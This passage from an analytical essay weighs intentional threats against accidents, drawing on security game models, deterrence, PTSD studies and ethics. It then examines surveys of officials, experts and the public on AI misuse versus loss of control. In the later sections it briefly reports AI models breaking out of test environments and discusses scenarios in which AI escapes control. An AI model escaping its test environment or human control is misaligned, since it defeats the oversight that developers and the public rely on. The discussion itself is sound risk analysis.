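Guarding one target also prevents less loss than it seems to. Spending the whole budget on A cuts the loss there from 100 to 50, but the attacker moves to B, so the defender saves only 40. The problem gets worse with more targets. Suppose there are twenty sites worth 60 each. Fully guarding one saves 1.5 on average against a storm, which has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting it, but nothing against an attacker who can choose any of the other nineteen. Spreading the budget evenly saves 1.5 against either.

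The fact that attackers adapt doesn't always justify spending more to defend against them. With two sites, the best plan saves 43.75 against an attacker and 25 against a storm, because the attacker would otherwise hit site A every time. With twenty equal sites, the same budget saves no more against an attacker than against a storm, and it may save nothing.

Attackers can also change how hard they try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled this with a formula for the chance that an attack does damage:

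P = a / [10(a + d + c)]

Here *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is spending on defence and *c* is the security the site already has. In one of their illustrations, *c* is 1 and the attacker values the damage at 500 units of effort. With no spending on defence, the attacker does best with an effort of about 6.1, and the chance of damage is 8.6 percent. If the defender spends 11.5 and the attacker doesn't react, the chance falls to 3.3 percent. But the attacker does best by roughly doubling the effort to 12.5, so the chance falls only to 5 percent. If the defender spends more than 11.5, the attacker cuts back, and if the defender spends 49, the attacker gives up.

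A second target can reverse the defender's priorities. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a single site is worth protecting from terrorists but not from natural disasters. Once the defender also has a site that the attacker wants much more, the defender should protect the original site only from natural disasters. Total spending falls from 1 unit to 0.9. Zhuang and Bier concluded that the US Department of Homeland Security's emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters "may have been misplaced". They made an exception for intelligence and border security, since an attacker can't avoid these by choosing another building.

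In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) also distinguished spending that protects a single site from spending that protects all of them. He further considered threats that can arise both deliberately and naturally, such as disease. A public health laboratory helps against both, and a terrorist can't make it useless by attacking a different city.

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence that attackers switch methods. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The detectors may still have been worthwhile, but counting only the hijackings they prevented would exaggerate their benefit.

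In the two-site example, splitting the budget can be the better plan even if the defender isn't sure that the attacker is strategic. This matters because the usual objection to these models is that they make attackers too clever. Most of the plotters Mueller and Stewart studied were amateurs, and an amateur may bomb a familiar place without comparing its defences with those of other places. Suppose the attacker either looks for the weaker site or chooses at random. Splitting is better whenever there is more than a one-in-four chance that the attacker will look for the weaker site, because it raises the expected loss by only 1.25 if the attacker chooses at random and lowers it by 3.75 otherwise.

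In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to treating attackers like failing machines. An engineer can estimate how often a pump breaks without affecting the pump, but an attacker can gather information and research several options before acting. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) studies defenders who know which of their sites are weak. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if someone attacks it, but may also reveal the weakness.

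A threat can adapt without intent. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, so doctors have to consider how the bacteria will change in response to treatment. An intentional threat may also be unable to adapt, such as a bomb on a timer when the person who set it is dead.

### What one event reveals about the next

An attack is also evidence that someone is able and willing to attack. Suppose a region averages one severe storm every ten years, based on a century of records. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a hostile group is active there, and that such a group would attack once a year on average. The expected number for the coming year is then 0.1 storms and 0.1 attacks. A storm hardly changes the expected number of storms, because it adds little to a hundred years of records. An attack shows that the group exists, so the expected number of attacks rises tenfold,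 to one a year.

A stronger response to the attack is then reasonable because the attack settles doubt about whether a lasting source of danger exists. An accident can settle this kind of doubt too. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a widely used valve has a design fault that would cause one explosion a year, the first explosion from that fault raises the expected number of explosions per year from 0.1 to one.

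An accident can also be a warning of further harm, as the first Boeing 737 MAX crash was for every aircraft with the same software. In October 2018 one of these airliners crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second accident, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

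If an attacker worked alone and is now dead or in prison, the main remaining question is whether others will copy the method. Most accidents, such as a leak from a corroded valve, don't carry this risk of imitation.

The information from an attack also goes out of date. Suppose police raid the hostile group, with an even chance of destroying it. If the group survived and still attacks once a year on average, it has only about a 5 percent chance of going three years without attacking. After three quiet years, the chance that it is still active therefore falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. This supports increasing protection rapidly after an attack, then reducing it gradually if nothing more happens.

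A patient enemy makes it riskier to scale back emergency measures after a quiet period. Extremists bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, more than eight years before September 11, so three quiet years after that bombing would have been weak evidence of safety. But a defender who treats every quiet year as a sign of patience could never learn that the danger has passed. To justify keeping emergency measures, officials need independent evidence that a group is still preparing, such as recruitment or purchases of explosives.

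### Can a strong response discourage others?

Prosecuting a bomber may deter other potential bombers, a benefit that no response to a lightning strike can have. A response to an attack could therefore be worth more than the harm it repairs. This argument assumes that potential attackers will hear of the response, expect the same treatment and care enough to change their plans.

After September 11, many officials doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter terrorists. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against them. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) similarly argued in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* that threatened retaliation, which had restrained both sides in the Cold War, could no longer be the main way to contain terrorist enemies. A hidden group has no capital city to threaten, and some of its members want to die.

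Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, replied that even highly motivated terrorists have aims that a government can put at risk. A group that wants to rule a territory may avoid attacks that would ruin its chances of doing so. The people who provide money, shelter or weapons may also have more to lose than a suicide bomber. If this is right, a government can deter parts of a terrorist network even when it can't deter the bomber.

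Defences can also deter attackers by making success unlikely. In Zhuang and Bier's illustration, the attacker gives up when defence spending reaches 49, without any threat of punishment. They also found that a defender generally gains by letting the attacker see the defences before the attacker chooses what to do. This finding is harder to apply when showing the defences would also reveal their gaps.

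Retaliation may achieve less than its supporters expect. In April 1986, American aircraft bombed Libya in response to a terrorist attack in Berlin. Enders and Sandler found that attacks on American and British targets then rose briefly before falling, with little lasting change. A government may also retaliate against the wrong people, which harms the innocent and teaches others that staying innocent won't protect them.

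Deterrence also works on carelessness. Fines and lawsuits can prevent accidents because a company that expects to pay for a fatal explosion has a reason to inspect its valves. Deterrence is a reason for a strong response whenever that response can still change someone's behaviour. It is not a reason to respond more strongly to a lone attacker whom nobody will imitate than to a manager who skipped inspections that all the company's competitors are skipping too.

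### Lasting psychological harm

An attack may also do more harm than an accident that kills the same number of people. The shocks in Gray and Wegner's experiment hurt more when participants believed their partner had intended them. If lasting psychological injury is also worse when harm is intentional, comparing death tolls leaves out part of the harm an attack does.

Researchers have studied this through post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which unwanted memories, avoidance and constant alertness last at least a month after a terrible event. *A Systematic Review of PTSD Prevalence and Trajectories* (Santiago, Ursano and colleagues, 2013) covers studies of 35 groups of adults who had directly experienced such events. Fourteen groups had suffered intentional harm, such as assault, terrorism or war, and 21 had been through events such as car crashes and earthquakes. The table shows the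 percentage with PTSD.

| Time since the event | Intentional, median | Intentional, mean | Unintentional, median | Unintentional, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.8 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| 3 months | 17.1 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| 6 months | 19.0 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
| 12 months | 23.3 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 14.8 |

The median PTSD rate doubled over the year after intentional harm and halved after unintentional harm, but the mean for intentional harm barely changed. Studies qualified if they measured PTSD at any two points in the year, so the rows probably cover different groups. The gap between intentional and unintentional harm at twelve months is more credible than the apparent doubling because it appears in both the medians and the means.

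Santiago and colleagues report that in the five studies of intentional harm that followed individuals, only 3.5 percent of PTSD cases began after the first assessment, at four to six weeks. They reached that figure by dividing one median by another. Adding up the cases instead gives 39 late cases out of 113, or 35 percent, and 26 of those 39 were soldiers wounded in battle. Late PTSD may therefore be fairly common after some kinds of violence, but one study of soldiers is weak evidence about people who survive a bombing at work.

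The groups also differed in other ways, such as the severity of what happened to them, their income and the help available afterwards. Santiago and colleagues cite another review, which found PTSD in 26 percent of people after intentional disasters, 10 percent after technological ones and 16 percent after natural ones. Those differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for conditions before the disaster and the kinds of people in each sample.

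Later evidence is mixed. Schincariol, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) prevalence*, combined 65 earlier meta-analyses and found PTSD in 25.4 percent of people after intentional events and 22.5 percent after unintentional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 survivors, that would mean about 29 more cases after an attack than after an accident, but the reported ranges are compatible with anything from roughly 50 fewer cases to 110 more.

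Comparing patients within the same hospitals avoids some of these problems. *Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis Identifies Risk Factors* (Ratanatharathorn, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) pooled records of 2,571 people treated in emergency or critical care in Australia, Israel, Japan and the Netherlands. Compared with people hurt in traffic accidents, assault victims had nearly 1.8 times the odds of PTSD that cleared up after the first two months, and about the same increase in the odds of lasting PTSD. But among people who had PTSD in those two months, assault victims were no more likely to remain ill. This suggests the extra harm begins early, which doesn't fit the rising medians in the 2013 review. Only 182 of the patients had been assaulted, so the estimates are rough.

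The risk of PTSD depends more on the kind of harm than on whether someone intended it. *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* (Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues, 2017) drew on interviews with 68,894 people in 24 countries. PTSD followed 19 percent of rapes and 11 percent of kidnappings, but 2.5 percent of physical assaults and 1.8 percent of muggings, compared with 2.6 percent of serious car accidents. Its duration also varied, and multiplying risk by average duration gives about 11 years of symptoms per 100 car accidents, about 5 per 100 physical assaults and more than 170 per 100 rapes.

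Officials can therefore reasonably count extra psychological harm after some attacks, and should pay for more treatment where it occurs. But the evidence doesn't support adding a fixed percentage to every intentional harm. These studies covered only survivors, so they can't show that deaths from attacks are worse than deaths from accidents.

### Is there more reason to prevent a murder than an accident?

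Suppose an attack and an accident would cause the same harm, including fear and trauma. Many people would still think it more important to stop the attack, because murder is wrong. They may reason that because killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, an onlooker has a stronger reason to prevent a murder than a fatal accident.

That conclusion does not follow. The duty not to kill forbids killing, but it doesn't determine which of two drowning swimmers a lifeguard should save if one slipped into the water and the other was pushed. The lifeguard didn't push anyone, and both swimmers will die without help.

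The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), called such duties agent-relative, meaning that each person has a special reason not to do the forbidden thing, beyond any reason to stop it from happening. Robert Nozick had made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If the duty not to kill were just a goal of reducing murders, it would require people to murder one person whenever that would prevent two other murders. Someone who rejects that conclusion can hold that murder is a terrible wrong and still think the lifeguard should toss a coin.

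Utilitarians reach the same answer about the lifeguard for a different reason. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people should prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. This principle applies regardless of how the bad thing came about. If both swimmers would lose equally good lives, the push matters only through its consequences, such as what the attacker might do next.

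On Amartya Sen's view, the push could matter in itself. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he argued that a rights violation itself makes an outcome worse, which gives other people a reason to prevent it. In his example, Donna can save a shopkeeper from a racist beating only by breaking into someone else's room to find out where the shopkeeper is. Sen thought she could be justified, even though she would violate a lesser right. On this view, saving the swimmer who was pushed prevents both a death and a rights violation, while saving the other swimmer prevents only a death.

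Thomas Hurka's theory in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) offers another possible reason. He argues that malice is bad in itself, apart from the damage it causes, so a murder includes something bad that an accidental death does not. But the attacker has already pushed the swimmer when the lifeguard arrives, so the lifeguard can't prevent the malice. Hurka also holds that an evil attitude is always less bad than the evil it is directed at, so if someone aims to cause one death and succeeds, the malice should add less badness than the death itself.

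Sen's argument may justify saving the swimmer who was pushed when everything else is equal. Letting two other swimmers drown to save that one is much harder to defend. Each of the two could object that a stranger's crime against someone else is a poor reason to let them die. A modest preference for preventing murder is therefore defensible, but spending money to prevent one murder when it could prevent dozens of accidental deaths needs another justification.

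Governments might have special duties that lifeguards don't. Nozick thought a legitimate state should do little more than enforce contracts and protect people from force, theft and fraud. Someone who accepts this would want public money to go to stopping bombers, and would leave people to insure themselves against lightning. But most governments also license chemical plants and decide how close to homes they may operate. A government that has taken on that responsibility can't easily claim that explosions at those plants are a private matter.

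Wrongdoing can also make more responses acceptable. Police may shoot a gunman to save a hostage, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save a patient. Intent isn't always required, though. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2005 that a careful driver who loses control of a car may be liable to defensive force, because the driver chose an activity that puts others at risk. A right to use force against an attacker also doesn't by itself justify a larger budget for preventing the attack.

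### A test for error

One way to tell whether a stronger response to hostile intent is justified or a mistake is to ask whether it would change if the intentional and accidental cases had equal future risk and total harm. People find this hard to imagine in general terms, so a specific case without the usual differences helps.

Imagine that a saboteur hid a timed bomb in one tank at the chemical plant and then died. Another tank has a cracked valve. Each tank has a 1-in-100 chance of exploding this year and killing fifteen workers, and the survivors would suffer equally in either case. A small repair team has time to make only one tank safe. The bomb can't adapt, the saboteur had no associates, and nobody outside the team will ever learn about the bomb.

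An official who now has no preference was probably responding to future risk or extra harm in ordinary cases. That response could still have been wrong, because the official may have misjudged the size of those differences. Someone who supports a costly programme because attackers adapt should be able to explain why the attackers won't switch to another target. The official's estimates also need checking against evidence, for example with Mueller and Stewart's break-even method.

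An official who still prefers to remove the bomb may hold a moral view like Sen's. To find out, one can ask whether the preference would change if the valve would kill twenty people, then thirty, then a hundred. An official who holds such a view should also weigh ordinary murders against accidental deaths at a similar ratio.

An error is more plausible if the official can't name any ratio, or still describes the bomb as more likely to explode after hearing that the chances are equal. Harm magnification could also explain the choice if the official remembers the bomb's possible damage as greater. Asking for the probability and the damage separately, after the choice, would help show which had happened.

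The same test can show that a response to an accident is too weak. In late 2018, American regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying while they waited for new software. Suppose they had learned that a saboteur had hidden a device in every plane, with the same chance of causing a crash and a remedy due on the same date. If they would have grounded the fleet that day, either they would have overreacted to the saboteur or they underreacted to the software. Given the second crash, it seems more likely that they underreacted to the software.

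## How officials and the public rank AI misuse by rivals against loss of control

American national security practitioners rank misuse by adversaries as the leading threat from AI, well ahead of people gradually handing control to AI systems. They may do so because intentional threats feel worse, or because they think misuse is more likely, more imminent or more clearly part of a security agency's job. Existing surveys can't separate these explanations, and some answers from the same practitioners are evidence against the first.

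### A survey of 111 practitioners

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 percent work or have worked for the US government, including retired generals, intelligence leaders and former senior officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department.

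Participants ranked what they saw as the top three threats from AI to US national security. Of these participants, 72 percent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems, at 39 percent each.

The same people thought loss of control quite likely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

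On more specific questions, dangers that nobody intends came first.

| Question | Top-ranked danger | Share placing it in their top three | Does anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats from AI to national security | Misuse by adversaries | 72% | Yes |
| Risks of using AI in the military | AI speeds up decisions beyond human command | 62% | No |
| Risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems (42 people) | Mistaken or ambiguous AI advice, tied with excessive trust in machines under time pressure | 62% each | No |

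In the military question, adversaries using AI to erode American technological superiority ranked only third, behind weapons that kill without human authorisation. In written answers, the nuclear group said they most feared accidental nuclear war, for instance after a false warning in a crisis. If hostile intent reliably made people rank a danger higher, deliberate interference with nuclear systems should have placed above accidental war. But the nuclear section was optional, and its 42 participants were mostly defence and weapons specialists who may know more than the others about past false alarms.

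The sample is not representative of American officials. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, which could have raised the 33 percent estimate. The effect on the ranking of misuse against loss of control is less clear.

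The order of the options could have affected the ranking, because everyone saw them in the same order and people tend to choose options near the top of a list. Randomizing the order for each person would have removed this problem.

### Other reasons to rank misuse first

The two options also described very different kinds of harm. The misuse option mentioned biological and cyber weapons, which suggest a sudden disaster with many victims, while "gradually ceding agency" describes a slow change and doesn't mention deaths. An AI system that escapes control and shuts down hospitals would have been a closer match. Some participants who worry about that outcome may not have recognised it in the option they saw.

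Participants may also have expected misuse to do more damage. Suppose a practitioner expects AI misuse to kill 20,000 people over the next ten years. The same practitioner accepts the survey's median 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control, but thinks this would lead to a million deaths only one time in a hundred. The expected toll from loss of control is then

0.33 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 3,300 deaths

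This person should rank misuse first even if they don't react to intent. If the chance of a million deaths after a loss of control were one in ten, the expected toll would be 33,000, and loss of control should come first. The survey didn't measure how much harm people expected if AI escaped control, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to their beliefs.

Their other estimates suggest that many don't expect a loss of control to be catastrophic. Only 26 percent put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or more, and that question also covered misuse. A majority put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1 percent. Some participants probably had smaller events in mind, such as an AI system operating outside human control for a few hours on one company's computers.

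Timing may matter too. Of the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33 percent said AI already meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapons, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. The full group's median estimate for when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Someone who thinks a serious loss of control requires AI that capable would naturally see misuse as the more urgent problem.

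Misuse by rivals also fits the work these officials do. The question was about threats to national security, and much of the American security establishment exists to watch foreign adversaries and respond to them. In Friedman's survey of 100 dangers, people gave higher priority to those they considered the government's responsibility. Officials could be ranking AI threats the same way, especially since many participants said no process exists for acting on a warning that AI is escaping control.

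A top-three ranking also doesn't show how much more one threat concerns people than another. If someone scored misuse at 71 out of 100, disinformation at 70, weak cybersecurity at 69 and loss of control at 68, loss of control would miss the top three by one point. If many participants' scores were this close, the gap between 72 and 39 percent could come from small differences in concern.

The practitioners' policy preferences suggest that they do take loss of control seriously, since people who cared only about hostile rivals would have less reason to want limits on their own country's AI. Only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous as the kind of AI the country should prioritise. About 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67 percent wanted a ban on autonomous cyber operations. Asked to weigh speed against safety,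 32 percent leaned towards safety, 29 percent leaned towards speed, and 38 percent chose a balanced approach.

### What the public expects

Most Americans expect foreign governments to use AI against them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 87 percent thought this kind of attack at least somewhat likely within the next two decades, including 43 percent who thought it very likely. In a poll of more than 2,000 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76 percent thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the country (MacKenzie, *Poll*).

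People could give these high figures without exaggerating the threat from enemies. If each year independently carries a 10 percent chance of an attack, the chance of at least one over twenty years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The Gallup question also set no minimum level of damage, so a minor AI-assisted hack of a government office could count. Neither report includes a question about AI escaping control, so we can't compare the public's expectations of the two dangers.

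Gallup found that a rival can change which risks people accept. Americans opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48 to 39 percent, but supported it by 53 to 32 percent if other countries developed them first. A reaction to hostile intent could explain part of this shift, but so could concern that a country without such weapons would be at a military disadvantage against one that has them.

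A study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, compares the two dangers on more equal terms. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes how 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. They saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each on the same five-point scale, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned".

The top three concerns were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI deliberately. Job losses came fourth. Handing more and more control to AI ranked lower, as did superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains.

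Intent alone doesn't explain this order, because weaponised AI drones also ranked below job losses. A drone attack is at least as hostile as a scam, but most Americans are more likely to have encountered a scam, so familiarity may have mattered more than malice. The descriptions also weren't equivalent. The scam description mentioned criminals who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent, while the short definition of superintelligence described an ability but not the harm it might do.

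The differences were also fairly small. Participants who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others, and their general level of concern accounted for about half the variation in their answers. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about every item except the possible suffering of AI systems.

No poll from 2026 appears to ask about rival misuse and loss of control in matching words. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in identical words what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, but neither risk was among them. It drew on two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. The topic closest to rival misuse was US competition with China, where 43 percent expected a negative effect, 5 percent expected a positive one, and 30 percent were not sure. More people expected harm to privacy (69 percent), children's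 safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). The question asked about the direction of AI's effect, not its importance, so these figures don't show that Americans care less about China than about privacy. Two more items in the same format, one on attacks by foreign governments and one on AI that nobody can control, would allow a direct comparison.

### How 272 experts rated the two dangers

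*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured both dangers against the same threshold. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 specialists from around the world about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

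For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy. They gave one estimate assuming no new precautions and another assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
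|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought that, without new precautions, a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was only about 1.2 times as likely as one from misalignment. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks ran from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, so the two risks may not differ. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so many who rated misalignment did not rate weapons. Each group may have overestimated the danger it works on.

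Harms that meet the shared threshold can also differ greatly in size. At $6.5 million per death, the figure Robinson and colleagues recommended for security rules, $100 billion equals about 15,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a week might pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. If experts pictured an event like that for cyberattacks and mass death for misalignment, similar probabilities would imply very different expected harm.

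When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most for any risk. Dangerous capabilities were chosen by 21.6 percent, and misalignment was not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks were about level with dangerous capabilities on the chance of catastrophe, but their lead on concern may not be an effect of intent, because the two results come from different groups of people. For the question about concern, everyone could choose from all 24 risks, including those outside their field.

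The rankings also depend on how the study divided up the risks. The "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines loss of human agency as a separate risk, which covers people delegating important decisions to AI. An expert who worries about losing control could therefore choose any of three options, which would split the votes for that concern. The study also divides misuse into weapons, disinformation and fraud. To compare the two dangers fairly, researchers would have to count how many experts chose at least one loss-of-control option and how many chose at least one misuse option.

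### How governments describe the two dangers

The Pentagon made the clearest official comparison in its AI strategy of January 2026, where it wrote, as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Moving slowly is dangerous mainly because a rival might move faster, while imperfect alignment means the military's own AI might not do what its commanders want. The Pentagon therefore ranked a danger that depends on an adversary above one that doesn't.

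This could be sound reasoning about an opponent who adapts. It could also reflect the interests of a department that wants to adopt new technology quickly. The sentence gives no probability or severity for either risk, so we can't tell from it whether officials reacted more strongly to a hostile cause than the expected harm justified.

Even if the Pentagon is right about which risk is larger, whether the military should skip safety tests depends on how much each risk changes with a little more or less speed. In an invented example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance of falling dangerously behind a rival and a 10 percent chance of a disaster from misaligned AI, and that each would cause 100 units of harm, for an expected loss of 30 + 10 = 40. Three months of extra testing might raise the first chance to 31 percent and cut the second to 6 percent, which lowers the expected loss to 37. The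 tests are then worthwhile, although falling behind remains by far the larger risk.

American policy has been more cautious about AI in nuclear weapons than in other military uses. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and give soldiers and intelligence analysts faster access to the most advanced AI models. A month later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Lawmakers can evidently take an unintended danger seriously when the possible damage is obvious and the rule requires little sacrifice.

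International reports have also described misuse in more concrete terms than loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts prepared for governments, covers already-reported harm from fake content in its section on malicious use, but describes loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". An official who read the report in early 2025 could reasonably have treated misuse as the more pressing problem. The contrast is weaker now that several AI models have broken out of their test environments.

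Chinese official writing sometimes ranks loss of control above deliberate misuse. One example is 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay first describes deliberate misuse, including faked recordings of politicians and AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and then the danger that military algorithms will misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. It calls it "more alarming" that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that such systems could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

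The essay may not represent a change in Chinese policy. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. But jacquesthibs also notes that the essay does not call for slowing AI development, and that some readers may see it as only the journal's own view.

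China also has a political reason to emphasise loss of control. The case for cooperation is stronger if the main danger is AI that no country can control, whereas the danger of AI being used by a hostile state strengthens the US case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Qing Yuan criticises countries that use security as a reason for export controls. A companion article on the journal's website 求是网, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), urges governments to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but opposes attempts to stretch the idea of national security. It suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring.

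People can blame a rival even for an accident. After an American company's models broke out of a test in July 2026, 钟言 (2026) explained on the *Qiushi* website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), that the AI had no ill intent and was only trying to finish its task. The commentary then blamed the American government for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. A reader could end up both worried about loss of control and angry with the United States, and a survey that listed loss of control and misuse by rivals as separate options would miss the connection.

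On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States and China had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs.

Neither government appears to publish separate budget totals for AI misuse and loss of control, so budgets can't show which one it ranks higher. The money would be hard to divide anyway, because testing whether a model can break into computers helps show both what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do if it escaped. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies. Software and cybersecurity received the most, an average of 22 points, but stronger cybersecurity protects against both dangers.

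### An experiment that would isolate intent

Researchers could test whether intent makes an AI disaster seem worse by describing two disasters that differ only in their cause, with the same death toll, probability and timing. No published experiment appears to have done this. The survey in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes two cases that come fairly close to this comparison. In one, a person deliberately uses AI to run a misinformation campaign that causes widespread harm. In the other, a person gets false health advice from an AI system during an emergency and shares it online, which contributes to widespread harm.

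But those questions concern who is responsible for the harm, not how serious it is or how much to spend on preventing it. Participants answered questions about the deliberate case at the start of the study and the innocent one at the end, so anything they read in between could affect the comparison. The harms also differ, since one comes from lies about current events and the other from bad medical advice.

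An attack by a rival differs from a domestic company losing control of its AI in two ways: someone intends the attack, and the people responsible are foreign. People often give outsiders less benefit of the doubt, so a better experiment would vary intent and nationality independently, which would require at least four versions of the same story.

| | Someone means to cause the harm | Nobody means to cause the harm |
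|---|---|---|
| Foreign | A rival state's officers order an AI to shut down water-treatment plants | The rival state's AI escapes control and shuts down the plants |
| Domestic | Extremists at home order an AI to shut down the plants | A domestic company's AI escapes control and shuts down the plants |

Each participant would read one of four versions. In all four, there would be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plants fail this year and 2,000 people in the same city die within a week. Participants would also read that engineers will replace the plants at the end of the year, so the event can't happen again, and that the operators have taken all recommended precautions, which rules out negligence.

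Participants would then divide $100 million between preventing this disaster and preventing a flood with the same probability and death toll. Each dollar would reduce either risk by the same amount. Suppose, on average, they gave $60 million to prevent the rival's attack, $52 million to prevent the escape of the rival's AI, $50 million to prevent the domestic attack and $42 million to prevent the escape of the domestic company's AI. The effect of intent would be

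[(60 − 52) + (50 − 42)] / 2 = $8 million

and the effect of foreignness would be

[(60 − 50) + (52 − 42)] / 2 = $10 million

A simpler experiment comparing only the rival's attack with the domestic company's escaped AI would have found a gap of $18 million. Researchers could easily have attributed all of it to intent, although more than half came from the threat's foreign origin.

People may see an escaped AI as having its own intentions, which would make the two columns less distinct. A fifth version, in which an ordinary software fault closes the plants, would show whether people treat an escaped AI more like an attacker or a broken machine.

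Participants may not believe the numbers they read. Someone who thinks hostile states attack all the time might read 1 in 1,000 and assume 1 in 100. After the budget question, researchers should ask participants for their own estimates of the probability and the death toll. If those estimates are higher for attacks than for accidents, the difference would probably explain some of any extra money participants give to preventing attacks.

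The experiment would need many more people than the 111 in the practitioner survey. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect of intent, a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 390 people in the two intentional versions combined and as many in the two unintentional ones. With 111 practitioners split into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect of more than half a standard deviation. Several hundred officials would be hard to recruit, but researchers could run the full experiment with the public and then give officials a shorter version in which each person judges several cases.

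If officials gave no more money to prevent AI attacks than AI escapes when the odds and deaths were equal, the preference they show for tackling misuse in ordinary surveys would probably come from beliefs about likelihood, timing or responsibility, which new evidence could change. If they gave more to prevent foreign disasters, whether deliberate or accidental, rivalry would explain the ranking better than intent.

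## Whether people treat an AI that escapes control as a malfunction, a betrayal or an attack

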